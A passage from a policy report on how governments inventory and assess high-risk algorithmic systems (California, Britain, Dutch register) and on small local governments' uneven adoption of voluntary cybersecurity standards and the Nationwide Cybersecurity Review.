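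The second round went better. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), released in June, covers 182 agencies, of which 175 returned the survey and seven were excused. Four agencies reported six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. The systems in use are three prison and parole tools, an exam-monitoring program and an AI-writing detector at California State University, and a fraud detector for unemployment claims.

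The department told the legislature that it found more systems because it evaluated the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). This explains only part of the increase, because the interviews in its published method were with agencies that had already reported a system. An agency that wrongly answered "none" again would probably not have been interviewed. The clearer instructions and the previous year's embarrassment may also have helped.

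Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began as a voluntary scheme and later became compulsory, so the two periods can be compared. Public bodies use its template to describe a tool, its effect on decisions, and its risks, and the completed records go on a public website. The government issued the standard in November 2021. By March 2024, the site held seven records. Computer Weekly reported that only eight of the 32 bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied.

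In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use the standard. The site had 33 records by January 2025, which the Public Accounts Committee considered slow progress in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The Government Digital Service reported 59 by May in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in April 2026. So departments published about one record every four months before the announcement and between four and five a month after it.

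The mandate explains only part of the increase. Departments were also using more AI by 2026, and a central team was working through the ministries and then the agencies. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led that work, told the Open Government Partnership, for *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. The mandate doesn't cover English councils, but some publish records anyway. Camden, in London, described a tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent. But the Government Digital Service's batch of new records in spring 2025 included only ten from local government and the devolved administrations combined, and England alone has more than 300 councils.

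The Dutch register has been voluntary since it opened in 2022, which makes it the closest of these schemes to the situation of a small American town, although Dutch municipalities are bigger and better staffed. In *AVG Onderzoek*, written for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) counted what the ten largest cities had registered. The table's right-hand column comes from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

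| City | Entries in Bagchi's count, 2025 | Entries on 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 |
| Utrecht | 41 | 45 |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 6 |
| Groningen | 15 | 15 |
| Tilburg | 13 | 13 |
| Almere | 1 | 15 |
| Breda | 0 | 2 |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 |

These cities are too similar for their use of algorithms to differ as much as their register entries do. Rotterdam's audit office had identified at least 60 very advanced and possibly risky algorithms, more than three times the 18 the city had registered. Breda had registered none, though journalists had shown in 2024 that it searched data on deprived neighbourhoods for signs of fraud and crime and used the results to send inspectors to people's homes. Nijmegen had told its council in May 2024 that it would join the register, but still had no entries when Bagchi checked.

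The register has since grown in many places, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, a rise of 40%. The extra entries from Breda and Nijmegen are therefore probably due more to a national push than to bad publicity. Parliament had passed several motions about the slow progress, and the ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the state secretary responsible still considered a legal duty to register unnecessary for the time being, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In the same letter, the state secretary asked the government's audit service to check whether the entries were complete and of good quality.

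White House budget office rules require U.S. federal agencies to list their AI uses. The number of listed uses more than doubled in a year, according to *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, which cites the 2024 inventory. The increase reflects both new AI and better counting, and the total doesn't separate them. A listing also doesn't prove that anyone assessed the system.

Even a city with specialists can find it hard to learn what its software does. San José founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 because vendors were hesitant to tell its digital privacy team how their products handled data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Listing the AI systems a city uses is one of the easier steps in assessing their risks, but San José and San Francisco, two of the most technically capable city governments in the country, did not release their first AI inventories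 until the first half of 2026, according to CalMatters.

### Deciding that the rule does not apply

Duties to assess nearly always depend on a category such as "high-risk", and the body using the system nearly always decides whether the system falls into it. That body has a reason to classify the system as lower-risk, to avoid the assessment. A wrong classification is harder to catch than an empty form because it comes with a justification.

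In California, six agencies first reported seven high-risk systems and then withdrew them, so more agencies left the list than stayed on it. The technology department published their reasons and agreed with all of them. Most of the reasons look sound. One system was ordinary cybersecurity software, and another was a camera system at a science museum with its AI features switched off. Two of Caltrans's systems informed transport research and made no decisions about individuals. The Department of Rehabilitation argued that its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" system only compiles data and is therefore exempt under the law. That may be true, but it is harder to judge from the two or three sentences available to outsiders.

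The technology department asked whether each reported system's automated features were in use, whether they materially affected actual people, in what area of life, and whether staff acted on a simple output immediately or weighed it in a longer review. A town clerk could ask the same questions, but they don't settle every case. The law names six areas of life, which don't include unemployment benefits or cannabis packaging. The two agencies responsible for those systems reported them anyway and added their own categories. An agency that wanted to avoid reporting could have used the same wording to leave its system out. The department also notes that the six areas don't cover tax-related systems.

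The Dutch cities differ even in whether they register the same tools. Bagchi found that almost all of them use software for parking checks and automated face recognition for passport checks, but only some register these tools. Under its guidance, the register should include high-risk systems and others that directly affect residents, but each municipality decides which of its systems qualify, without effective supervision.

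In 2025 the Dutch tax authority put none of its algorithms in the top category and 84 in the one below, "impactful", according to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The classification may well be legally correct, but it is odd for a service whose treatment of childcare benefits became a national scandal in which algorithms played a part. The Dutch register does include "impactful" systems, and by then the tax authority had worked through 39 of the 84 and published 35 descriptions. With only a "high-risk" category, as in California, none of the 84 would have been visible.

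Britain's success has the same limit. Departments met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. But each department drew up its own list, and the commitment left out their associated public bodies. A tool is in scope only if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or if it interacts with the public directly. Canada's federal questionnaire has a similar weakness, since departments score themselves.

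### Completed forms, unchanged systems

The best count of actual assessments comes from the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer. In 2024, 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems for its *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. Of these, 120 were in use and many others were experiments. For 54% of the systems, the organisations could not demonstrate that they had weighed the risks. Not all of these are breaches, because a low-risk tool may need no formal assessment. But a few organisations were not sure whether they used AI that European law prohibits, and the organisations could not say how well 35% of the systems in use worked. These are ministries and national agencies with access to every instrument the Dutch government has designed.

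Bagchi used the freedom of information law to ask the ten big cities for their assessments, focusing on algorithms that detect fraud or profile people, where a data protection assessment is most likely to be compulsory. Eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for replying. Some cities had not carried out an assessment, and some of the assessments were not thorough enough. Bits of Freedom campaigns for a compulsory register and chose the most intrusive systems, so other Dutch algorithms may have been assessed better, though the ones it chose most needed an assessment.

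The Algorithm Register has an entry for a tool that helps the health care inspectorate decide which new providers to look at first. The entry lists the tool's category, its status, and "DPIA", for data protection impact assessment. Readers can learn from this that an assessment document exists, but not whether its author found a problem.

California asks for more, and its six entries for systems in use vary a lot. In its entry for Turnitin, which flags essays that AI may have written, the university acknowledges that outside studies found false positives, especially for students who aren't native English speakers. It lists encryption, privacy rules, staff training and an appeals process as safeguards, but no measure of the tool's accuracy on its own students and no check for bias, the risk it acknowledged. The entry for Proctorio, the exam monitor, has no accuracy or bias check either, although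 the software analyses faces and gaze. The unemployment agency promises a thorough analysis "if any biases were detected", but detecting them would require someone to check.

The prison system's entries show more testing, since university researchers revalidated its reoffending score. But the appeals process listed among its "risk mitigation measures" is poor. A prisoner who disputes the automated score must go to the county that reported the criminal record, because the corrections department cannot change it. The highest score bars a prisoner from a community re-entry programme.

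Australia has had a similar experience with a simpler document, a statement about AI use that most national departments and agencies have had to publish since February 2025. A year later, a study led by University of Sydney researchers found that many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

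American cities are further behind, though their policies are ambitious. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, analysed public AI documents from 21 cities and counties. These governments commonly promised to identify and reduce risks such as bias, to be open about their use of AI, and to keep people accountable for decisions. The analysis covers only what the governments wrote, so it doesn't show how many went on to assess a system. Governments that publish a policy are also likely to be more motivated than those that don't.

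A government can ignore a good assessment, as Breda did. The city's data protection officer advised against the neighbourhood searches, but the city went ahead and later told journalists it had known there was no legal basis for them. A larger staff didn't help, because the person with the expertise could not stop the people who wanted the searches.

In Amsterdam, review did lead to changes. The city built an algorithm called Slimme Check ("Smart Check") to help staff investigate welfare fraud, corrected it for discrimination, and then abandoned it because the remaining risk was too high. It also stopped using a tool that predicted which young people might commit crimes. Still, Amsterdam's audit office found that the city's political leaders were not making the hard decisions about whether to use an algorithm at all.

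Demanding reviews can also produce pressure to weaken the rule. San Diego's surveillance-technology ordinance requires an impact report and a council vote on the equipment it covers, such as cameras and plate readers. After the reviews piled up, the council amended the ordinance to reduce the workload. A narrower list may get more attention, so the change isn't necessarily a failure. But it suggests that a big city will change a rule that takes too much staff time, and a small town with a voluntary rule would not need a vote to drop it.

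### What the better performers had

Having a named person responsible wasn't enough. In both rounds, California's technology department asked each agency's chief information officer to identify its systems, but none reported a high-risk system in the first round. In Britain, the central team worked with departments' chief data officers, gave them a template, followed up, and had a target date. Combining a responsible officer with a template, follow-up and a target date seems to matter more than the officer's job title.

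Checking a system before launch also seems to help. The most careful entry in California's inventory is for a tool still in development, an image analyser based on an OpenAI model that the Department of Cannabis Control is building to judge whether packaging would appeal to children. Staff ran several rounds of tests on hundreds of images and compared the results with inspectors' judgments. They also wrote a risk assessment, which the technology department reviewed, as state policy requires for generative AI. None of the entries for older systems mentions a review of that kind. The tool has weaknesses (its developers did no research beyond the market for image software), and one example doesn't prove much. Still, it is much easier to insist on a test before staff depend on a product, and COMPAS had been running for at least a decade before anyone put it on a list.

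The university system's abandoned trial may be another case. One campus spent part of 2025 building a chatbot to sort job applications and dropped it in October. The inventory doesn't include the reason, so the decision can't be counted as a success for assessment.

Publication helped mainly because outsiders read what was published. CalMatters could compare California's first list with what it already knew about prisons and unemployment claims, and Bagchi could compare Breda's empty page with newspaper reports. Few members of the public consult such records. Gavin Freeguard, a policy associate at the campaign group Connected by Data, told the Open Government Partnership that civil society organisations use them on the public's behalf. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service analysed how well Britain's records increase public understanding and trust. A separate question, more important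 for small governments, is whether writing a record leads a department to change a tool.

### Fewer systems, but far fewer people

The comparison with large bodies could be unfair to small towns, which have fewer AI systems to find and assess. Amsterdam has 69 entries in the register, while the example town of 4,000 people had six products with AI, only two of them high-risk. A clerk can find these by asking a few colleagues, whereas California's technology department had to survey 182 agencies. A system can also go unnoticed more easily in a large organisation.

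The Dutch register allows a rough test because it covers places of every size. Of the 295 municipalities counted in June 2026, out of 342 in the country, about 170 (58%) had published at least one entry. Another 26% had joined without publishing anything, and 16% had not joined. Size does not explain which group a municipality is in. Two small islands, Vlieland and Schiermonnikoog, which has fewer than 1,000 residents, had each published one entry. Asten, a town of about 17,000, had published 13, almost as many as Groningen. Maastricht and Dordrecht, each with around 120,000 people, had joined and published nothing.

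So a very small government can take part in a voluntary scheme, but this is limited evidence that small governments elsewhere would complete risk assessments. One entry from an island may describe a standard product that dozens of municipalities use, and the vendor or a neighbouring municipality would then probably have supplied most of the text. Dutch municipalities also administer welfare and permits and have professional staff, unlike many American townships of the same population. The entries are descriptions, which take much less work than assessments.

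California offers a smaller piece of evidence. Its first survey went to tiny bodies such as the Acupuncture Board, and nearly all of them replied, though they may have had help from the larger department that houses them. Apparently even a very small office will answer a short question if someone sends a reminder every week. But "none" is the quickest answer, and nobody seems to have checked whether it was true.

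Having fewer systems doesn't mean a government would spend a smaller share of its staff time assessing them. If Rotterdam screened and briefly assessed all 60 of the risky algorithms its audit office identified, at the 34 hours per system estimated earlier for the example town, the work would take 2,040 hours, a little more than one employee's working year. If the city has 10,000 employees, that is about 0.01% of their time. The example town's 54 staff hours are about 0.2% of the working time of twelve full-time employees, more than twenty times Rotterdam's share. Those hours don't include the work of outsiders the town would have to pay.

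By the same arithmetic, lack of staff time was probably not the main reason Rotterdam's list was short, because a city that size could have assigned one person to the job. Large bodies seem to leave this work undone because it has no deadline, or because the department that owns the system would rather not know what an assessment would find. Small governments probably have these problems as well as a shortage of time. But a town has the advantage that a single determined clerk or police chief can get the whole organisation to act, which no one can do in a state government with 182 agencies.

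However, the large bodies that improved did so under pressure that towns rarely face. Dutch ministers had to answer parliamentary motions, British departments had a committee and a central team, and Californian agencies had reporters who knew what was missing from the list. Normally no one will question a township that skips its assessment. Small governments left to themselves should therefore do worse than these larger bodies. The Dutch ministries showed a risk assessment for 46% of their AI systems, a figure better treated as an upper limit for small governments than as a forecast.

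## How far did small governments adopt security standards in the ransomware years?

Few townships face questions about their AI from a parliament or the press. Over the past decade, though, local governments of every size have been under pressure from ransomware attacks, in which criminals break into computers, encrypt the files and demand money for the key. Free security guidance was available throughout, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework from 2014. Some states have since made parts of it compulsory, but for most of the period a town could ignore it without penalty. In a small office, the few people who would have had to follow that guidance are the same ones who would now have to assess AI. Their record shows what local governments do with a voluntary standard when the danger is well known and can shut down their own offices.

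### Atlanta and Baltimore

In March 2018 attackers held Atlanta's IT systems hostage for several days, and the city spent about $17 million on recovery. A similar attack on Baltimore in May 2019 cost about $19 million, according to *Local government cyber insecurity* (Norris, Mateczun and colleagues, 2024). Atlanta's mayor, Keisha Bottoms, admitted afterwards that security had not been a top priority and said it had "gone to the front of the line."

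Baltimore evidently learned little from a ransomware attack in 2018, which did much less damage than the one that followed. A few months before the second attack, the city's chief information officer told the planning commission that the city was "woefully behind" on security capabilities, staff and infrastructure. The people who controlled the money didn't act on his warning, and the city fired him after the attack. A lack of expertise can't explain what happened, because Baltimore had an IT department and someone in it who understood the problem.

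### Who answered the surveys

Four surveys between 2016 and 2022 cover local government security across the country. The first is the largest with published detail. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, working with ICMA, sent it to all 3,423 municipalities and counties with at least 25,000 residents. *Managing cybersecurity at the grassroots* (Norris, Mateczun and colleagues, 2020) reports that 406 of them, or 11.9%, answered. The response rate was 22% among governments with more than 500,000 residents and 11% among those with 25,000 to 50,000.

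The threshold of 25,000 left out about nine in ten of the country's general-purpose local governments. Of the respondents who gave their profession, 89% worked in IT, so most answers came from places that had an IT professional to fill in the form.

*Cyberattacks at the Grass Roots* (Norris, Mateczun and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researchers telephoned large governments that hadn't replied to the survey, some officials said their answers might reveal weaknesses. The governments with the most weaknesses could therefore have been the least likely to reply, which would make the results look too good. But a careful security officer may refuse such questions on principle, so the direction of the bias is less certain than it is for surveys about AI.

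For the 2018 survey, Hatcher, Meares and Heslen (2020) approached 2,436 governments and received answers from 168 city officials, a response rate of 7%. For *Cyberattacks on local governments 2020* (2023), Norris and Mateczun questioned chief information officers, security officers and IT directors in 2020, but from only eleven cities and three counties, most of them large and comparatively well funded. A second national survey followed in 2022.

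### Simple rules and missing plans

In 2016, the governments that answered the questionnaire had mostly adopted the rules that were easiest to write and enforce. The table gives two figures for each rule because ICMA and the university team published different results from the same questionnaire.

| Formal written rule or plan, 2016 | ICMA's summary | Norris and colleagues | Adopters who rated it highly effective |
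|---|---|---|---|
| How passwords are made | 77% | 71% | 56% |
| Regular password changes | 77% | 70% | 58% |
| Staff use of their own devices | 62% | 54% | 42% |
| Security policy, standards, strategy or plan | 48% | 40% | 20% |
| Standards for cloud vendors' contracts | 36% | 28% | 37% |
| Plan for recovering from a breach | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| Risk management plan | 33% | 27% | 19% |

The two versions give nearly the same number of "no" answers. For a security policy, the journal article reports 179, and the percentages in ICMA's *Cybersecurity 2016 Survey* work out to about 181. But the article reports 120 "yes" answers, while ICMA's percentages work out to about 165. About 45 governments that said they had a policy therefore seem to be missing from the article's count, and the other rows show the same pattern. ICMA's figures are probably closer to what the respondents said, though ICMA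 warns that they describe only the governments that answered.

Fewer than half as many governments had a risk management plan as had password rules. An IT manager can set a password rule once and the software will enforce it, but a risk management plan requires people to decide what could go wrong, how much it matters and who will deal with it. Respondents also rated password rules the most effective. But in 2017, a year after the survey, NIST advised against forcing people to change passwords regularly, the second most common written rule in local government, because some studies had found it counterproductive.

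Risk assessment looks much better at first. Nearly 80% of respondents said that their government carried out a security risk assessment at least every two years, and only 13.5% said it never did. If accurate, the 80% figure would be the most hopeful evidence in the record that small governments might assess AI voluntarily.

The risk assessments that local governments reported in ICMA's 2016 survey were probably not all written. About 10% of respondents claimed to do one at least every month, which sounds more like an automated network scan than an examination of what could go wrong. Only a third of the governments had a written risk management plan, so nearly half must have assessed their risks without one. An earlier survey of officials in Florida's 67 counties, published in 2012, found that 46% of respondents' governments had conducted a risk assessment. ICMA's questionnaire didn't define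 the term, so a respondent whose vendor had once run a scan could honestly answer "yes". A survey that asks towns whether they "assess" their AI would have the same problem.

The respondents were also more confident than their preparations justified. About 48% rated their ability to recover from ransomware as very good or excellent, the highest share for any of the eight abilities the survey asked about, but only about a third had a written plan for recovering from a breach of any kind. Good backups could explain some of the difference, since a city can restore its files without a written plan. But 29% didn't know how often attackers tried to get into their systems, and more than half kept no count of attacks.

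Nearly a third of governments (32%) never gave their employees security awareness training, half never gave it to elected officials, and 62% never gave it to contractors. About 41% had never held an exercise to practise responding to an attack.

### Whether adoption rose as the attacks spread

In Hatcher's 2018 survey, 71% of cities had a formal security policy, compared with 48% in ICMA's 2016 survey. Atlanta's ransomware attack fell between the two surveys, but the timing alone doesn't show that ransomware led cities to write policies.

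The samples don't support much of that conclusion. Hatcher and colleagues surveyed only cities, while a third of the 2016 respondents were counties. "A formal policy" may also have been an easier standard to meet than the 2016 wording. With a 7% response rate, governments that were proud of their policies could be heavily overrepresented. Some of the increase is probably real, but nobody can say how much.

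The same survey found poor security practice, with only 37% of the cities keeping a record of attacks and 41% giving no ongoing training. Even if every city that kept a record also had a policy, 34% of all the cities, or nearly half of those with a policy, had a policy but kept no record. The share keeping a record had fallen from 46% in 2016, while the share with a policy had risen. Cities writing policies for show would produce that pattern, but so could the change in samples. Hatcher and colleagues concluded that cities needed to build security into daily management by tracking their data, bringing in outside auditors and training managers.

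In the 2020 survey of 14 governments, IT officials rated 79% of elected executives as mostly or exceptionally supportive of security, along with 57% of top appointed administrators and half of department heads. In their 2024 article, Norris and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on 2016, but they compare support in 2020 with awareness in 2016. The 2016 survey also asked about support, and 54% of respondents reported strong or full support from the top appointed manager, 35% from the elected executive and 33% from department managers. Compared with those figures, support in 2020 was much higher among elected executives but only slightly higher among appointed managers. However, the 79% represents only eleven people, and the 14 governments were mostly big. Half of them had suffered a breach in the previous year, which may have increased support for security.

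The 2022 survey is the better test because it returned to a national sample. Norris and Mateczun used it for two articles. *Managing cybersecurity in local governments* (2025) describes effective management of security as "largely absent at the American grassroots", the same words they had used about 2016. *Adoption of cybersecurity policies at the grassroots* (2025) compares all four surveys and concludes that local governments "have not done an adequate job" of adopting policies and had lagged in taking specific actions. A few local governments had made agreements with other organisations for help with security or recovery.

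These researchers consider anything short of near-universal adoption inadequate, so their judgments are compatible with a moderate rise in adoption but not a dramatic one. After six years of well-publicised attacks, with free guidance available throughout, those who had followed the subject longest were still making the same judgment.

Smaller industry surveys show security budgets growing faster than security practices improved. The Public Technology Institute, part of the trade association CompTIA, surveyed only a little over 75 local government IT executives for CompTIA's *2022 Local Government Cybersecurity National Survey* (2022), according to the news site MeriTalk SLG. Of those executives, 70% reported a larger security budget than before, but 63% considered their budget inadequate. The institute's survey from the previous year, covered in StateTech's *Local Officials Are Sometimes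 Exempted from Cybersecurity Awareness Training* (2021), found that nearly a quarter of local officials and their staff could opt out of security awareness training. Training costs little compared with equipment, and the governments surveyed had IT executives who could insist on it.

The 2016 respondents had described the same preference. Over the previous five years, 59% of their governments had increased spending on security technology, but only 39% had increased it on policies and procedures and 33% on training. More than half rated their technology as meeting current best practice, while fewer than a third said so of their policies. A government can buy technology in one decision, but policies, procedures and training need someone's attention every month.

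### Small places and the NIST framework

Governments of different sizes answered the 2016 survey in similar ways. Norris and colleagues tested whether seven characteristics, including population, income and form of government, predicted 57 security outcomes. Of the 399 comparisons, 65 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. The significant relationships were mostly weak, and more than half ran in the opposite direction to the researchers' predictions.

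Larger governments in the sample seem to have been only a little more careful about security than smaller ones. But the smallest had 25,000 residents, and nearly all the respondents had an IT department in charge of security. The survey did not cover governments below that size, many of which have no IT department, so it doesn't show that a town of 4,000 would do as well as a city of 400,000.

The closest thing to a survey of very small organisations comes from Kansas. In spring 2024, researchers at Fort Hays State University sent a questionnaire to randomly chosen organisations with 3 to 300 employees, and 502 replied, a response rate of 4.7%. About half had fewer than ten full-time employees. *Kansas Small Organizations Cybersecurity Survey 2024* (Zollinger, 2024) reports that 65% of respondents were businesses, while only 11% were government offices and 6% were schools, so at most about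 85 were public bodies.

In that mixed group, 51% agreed that their organisation had no security policy and was unprepared for an incident, and 37% had received formal security training. Although 92% said they understood the potential impact of a breach and 74% agreed that training employees was crucial, 56% said they were willing to invest in it. Only 28% agreed that they would set aside budget and resources for regular training, and 24% knew of any local or online training resources. Small government offices are probably much like small businesses here, because both depend on whether one busy person has time.

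The evidence on the NIST framework itself is thinner. One conclusion of the 2016 survey was that local governments didn't know of recommended security standards or hadn't put them into practice. When ICMA asked how important different sources were to security staff for learning about problems and good practice, 43% of respondents rated other local governments as very or extremely important, 41% vendors and 40% the FBI. NIST ranked below all three. The Nationwide Cybersecurity Review measured practice against the framework more directly, but only for governments that took part.

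In *Local Government Cybersecurity Analysis*, Hossain, Yigitcanlar and colleagues (2024) searched government websites in late 2023 for security policies in English and found 38, from Australia, Canada, England, India and the United States. They compared each policy with the 22 categories in the 2024 version of the framework. None covered all 22, and 24 of the 38 covered fewer than half.

Nine of the 38 documents in the study belong to Australian or Indian states. Of the other 29, ten come from places with fewer than 10,000 residents, including King Island in Tasmania, with about 1,600, and an English parish with about 3,100. So some very small governments publish written security policies, but the study can't show how many, because it started from policies that a search engine could find.

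A municipality's size predicted what its security policy covered about as poorly as it had in 2016. Greenview, a Canadian municipality of about 8,600, covered twelve categories, one more than Vancouver. San Francisco's policy covered three and Albuquerque's covered one. Big cities presumably keep much of their security detail in other documents, some of them private, so a short public policy doesn't prove weak security.

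Only 14 of the 38 policies dealt with risk assessment. The only Australian ones that did were those of the state of New South Wales and a council with 218,000 residents. The small Australian councils had written security rules, but none about assessing their own risks. Four policies covered risks from suppliers, and only one of them, New York's, was American. Most AI reaches town halls through suppliers, so a town that extended its security policy to AI would usually find nothing in it about checking vendors.

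None of the policies addressed oversight, which in the framework means using the results of risk management to adjust the strategy. NIST added that category in 2024, after all the policies had appeared. But three other categories added that year turned up in 21 to 27 of the documents, because councils had thought of them without NIST's help, so newness alone doesn't explain why oversight was missing.

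Some small governments did adopt the framework's language. The Town of Norwich, with about 6,500 residents, has a 2020 policy that commits the town to "develop and implement appropriate activities to take action" when it detects a security event, which is almost word for word the framework's definition of its Respond function. Borrowing the sentence is sensible, and it may be the only realistic way for a small town to get a policy. But an employee couldn't learn from it whom to call when ransomware locks the town's computers. A town could just as easily copy the four functions of the AI RMF into a policy without learning anything about its license plate readers.

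Hossain and colleagues report that Western Australia's auditor general checked the security policy documents of 15 local governments and found that three had up-to-date policies, nine had outdated or inadequate ones, and three had none. If all twelve with a document had answered "yes" on a questionnaire, 80% would have appeared to have a policy, though only 20% had a current and adequate one. The sample is small and may not be typical, but a gap that wide is a reason to discount every self-reported figure in this record, including Hatcher's 71%.

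A reasonable guess is that 10% to 25% of low-capacity governments in the United States have a written plan for managing security risks that someone has looked at in the past two years. The upper end starts from the third of larger governments that claimed to have a risk management plan in 2016, reduced to account for small governments without IT staff and for plans that are written but not used. Fewer than one in five Michigan jurisdictions have a formal risk assessment policy for ordinary hazards, which is consistent with this range. The estimate isn't lower because adoption may have grown since 2016.

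### Did an attack change behaviour?

Elected officials started paying attention to security. Route Fifty's *Local cyber budgets growing but still inadequate, survey finds* (2022) reports that 61% of IT executives in the institute's 2022 survey described their elected leaders as "somewhat engaged or familiar" with it. Alan Shark, who ran the institute, attributed this to repeated attacks on governments of all sizes. Larger budgets and the remark by Atlanta's mayor are consistent with this.

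Baltimore doesn't fit this pattern. Before the May 2019 attack, the city had already suffered a smaller one, its expert had publicly named the weaknesses, and Atlanta's experience had shown how much an attack might cost. The earlier attack may even have done harm by suggesting that the city could cope.

To separate the effect of attacks from other changes, researchers would have to follow the same governments before and after they, or their neighbours, were hit. The national surveys didn't do this. *Local Government Cybersecurity*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, that draws on the 2016 and 2022 data, lists the lack of such a design among its limitations. Norris and colleagues also suspected that if nearly every government is under constant attack, there is little variation in the threat to compare.

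Fear of attacks seems to have led organisations to work on prevention before planning their response. Route Fifty's *States Unclear About What Constitutes ‘Reasonable’ Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a survey of public and private leaders in which most organisations had taken steps to prevent incidents, but considerably fewer had a plan for responding to one. *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that many state and local governments still lacked the money, staff and technology for strong security in April 2026. ITIF now recommends minimum security standards for government technology, after seeing how little voluntary ones achieved.

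Insurance may have prompted small governments to assess their security more reliably than fear of attacks did. In 2016, 45% of the governments that answered the question had insurance against cyberattacks, and uptake grew between 2020 and 2021, according to StateTech. Insurers that had paid for attacks began asking harder questions. Shark told Route Fifty that by 2022 some applications had grown from 11 pages to at least 27. Norris and colleagues point out that insurers may require applicants to complete risk management exercises, which can expose weaknesses even if the government never buys the policy. For a town without an IT department, the insurer's form may well have been its first security assessment.

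That form works because the applicant wants insurance from the company reading it. But some insurers left the market, and Shark expected only half of local governments to end up with adequate cover. The governments least able to answer 27 pages of questions are likely to be among those without it.

Towns have less to fear from AI than from ransomware. Ransomware locks a town's own files, and the council finds out within hours. When a license plate reader misreads a number, the harm falls on a driver, and the council may never hear about it. A lawsuit could make the town pay, and an insurer that had paid for such lawsuits would start asking about the cameras. Until then, the fear that improved town security, slowly and unevenly, is mostly missing for AI.

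### The same barriers in a different order

IT staff in the 2016 survey rated a list of barriers to better security, while respondents to ICMA's 2024 survey on AI could pick only three barriers. The methods differ too much for small gaps between the results to mean anything, but large gaps are informative.

| Barrier | Security, 2016 (somewhat severe or severe) | AI, 2024 (among the top three) |
|---|---|---|
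| Lack of awareness or understanding | 31% | 77% |
| Too few staff, or too few trained staff | 53% | 53% |
| Lack of funds | 53% | 40% |
| Lack of support from elected officials | 14% | 10% |

The top barrier on the security list was the inability to pay competitive salaries, which 59% rated as somewhat severe or severe. Security staff knew what they needed but couldn't afford to hire the people. Salaries hardly come up in the AI surveys, and officials mostly say they don't yet understand the AI they would be assessing.

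This could make AI assessments easier to adopt than security standards. A training session costs far less than a security analyst, and a short assessment of two systems takes a few dozen hours rather than a permanent post. No attacker is trying to defeat the clerk's log of false plate-reader alerts. However, nearly all the Kansas respondents said they understood what a breach could do to them. Just over half were willing to invest in training, and only 28% agreed to set aside a budget for it regularly, so better understanding alone may not produce many assessments.

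Few respondents in 2016 called a lack of support from elected officials a severe barrier, but officials can be supportive while leaving security to someone else. In the same survey, 67% said that their top elected officials saw security as mainly a matter for technologists, and only 9% said that those officials saw an important role for themselves. The dissertation's analysis also links security readiness to governance and leaders' engagement, not only technology, though its method shows which answers tend to go together and does not establish cause.

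A county with an IT director can delegate security and get some results, even if they aren't sufficient. Townships usually have no technical staff, so when they leave AI to the technologists, nobody is responsible for it.

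## What happened when a free security self-assessment was tied to grants and then released?

The national surveys of security came years apart and reached different governments each time. The Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR) is a steadier measure, because it ran every year from 2013 and its organisers counted who took part. It was voluntary at first, but in 2019 the federal government made it a condition of some grants. In 2025 the government withdrew both the condition and the money for the review.

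Congress asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2009 for a way to assess network security at every level of government, according to DHS's *Nationwide Cyber Security Review Assessment* (2018). DHS ran the first round of the review in 2011 and later paid the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) to produce it. MS-ISAC is a membership service, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, that sends security alerts to state and local governments and helps them monitor their networks.

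### A two-hour form

Any state agency, tribe or local government could take the review for free. MS-ISAC's *2018 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2019) counts cities, counties, boroughs, school districts, public libraries and authorities as local. Whoever managed the organisation's security was meant to answer the questions, and in a township that is probably the clerk, if anyone. From 2015 the questions followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and by 2018 there were 108, one for each of the framework's most detailed outcomes. DHS estimated that the review took about two hours, or a little over a minute per question. The office staff of the example town of 4,000 can spare two hours in a week.

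For each outcome, participants chose one of eight answers on a seven-point scale.

| Score | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not performed | Nothing is in place |
| 2 | Informally performed | Staff may do it, but without documents or formal approval |
| 3 | Documented policy | A formal policy exists |
| 4 | Partially documented standards or procedures | There is a policy, and staff have begun writing procedures |
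| 5 | Implementation in process | Policies and procedures are complete, and staff are putting them into practice |
| 5 | Risk formally accepted | The organisation chose not to do it, based on a risk assessment |
| 6 | Tested and verified | Someone has tested that it works |
| 7 | Optimized | Someone tests and reviews it regularly |

A group of state and local security professionals set 5 as the recommended minimum.

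The scale measures paperwork as well as practice. A town whose IT contractor has backed up its files every night for ten years without a written procedure scores 2 on backups, while a town with a backup policy that nobody follows scores 3. A town that says it has studied a risk and decided to accept it scores 5, which is sensible, but nobody checked whether the study took place.

Participants received a private report comparing them with similar organisations, and Congress received anonymous summaries. Even state officials who might have helped a struggling town couldn't see its answers. Gergen, an official in North Dakota, told StateScoop it would be useful for MS-ISAC to share how the state's local governments had scored. Unlike an applicant for cyber insurance, a town taking the NCSR faced no consequence for a poor score, and no outsider could question a suspiciously good one.

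### The jump in 2019

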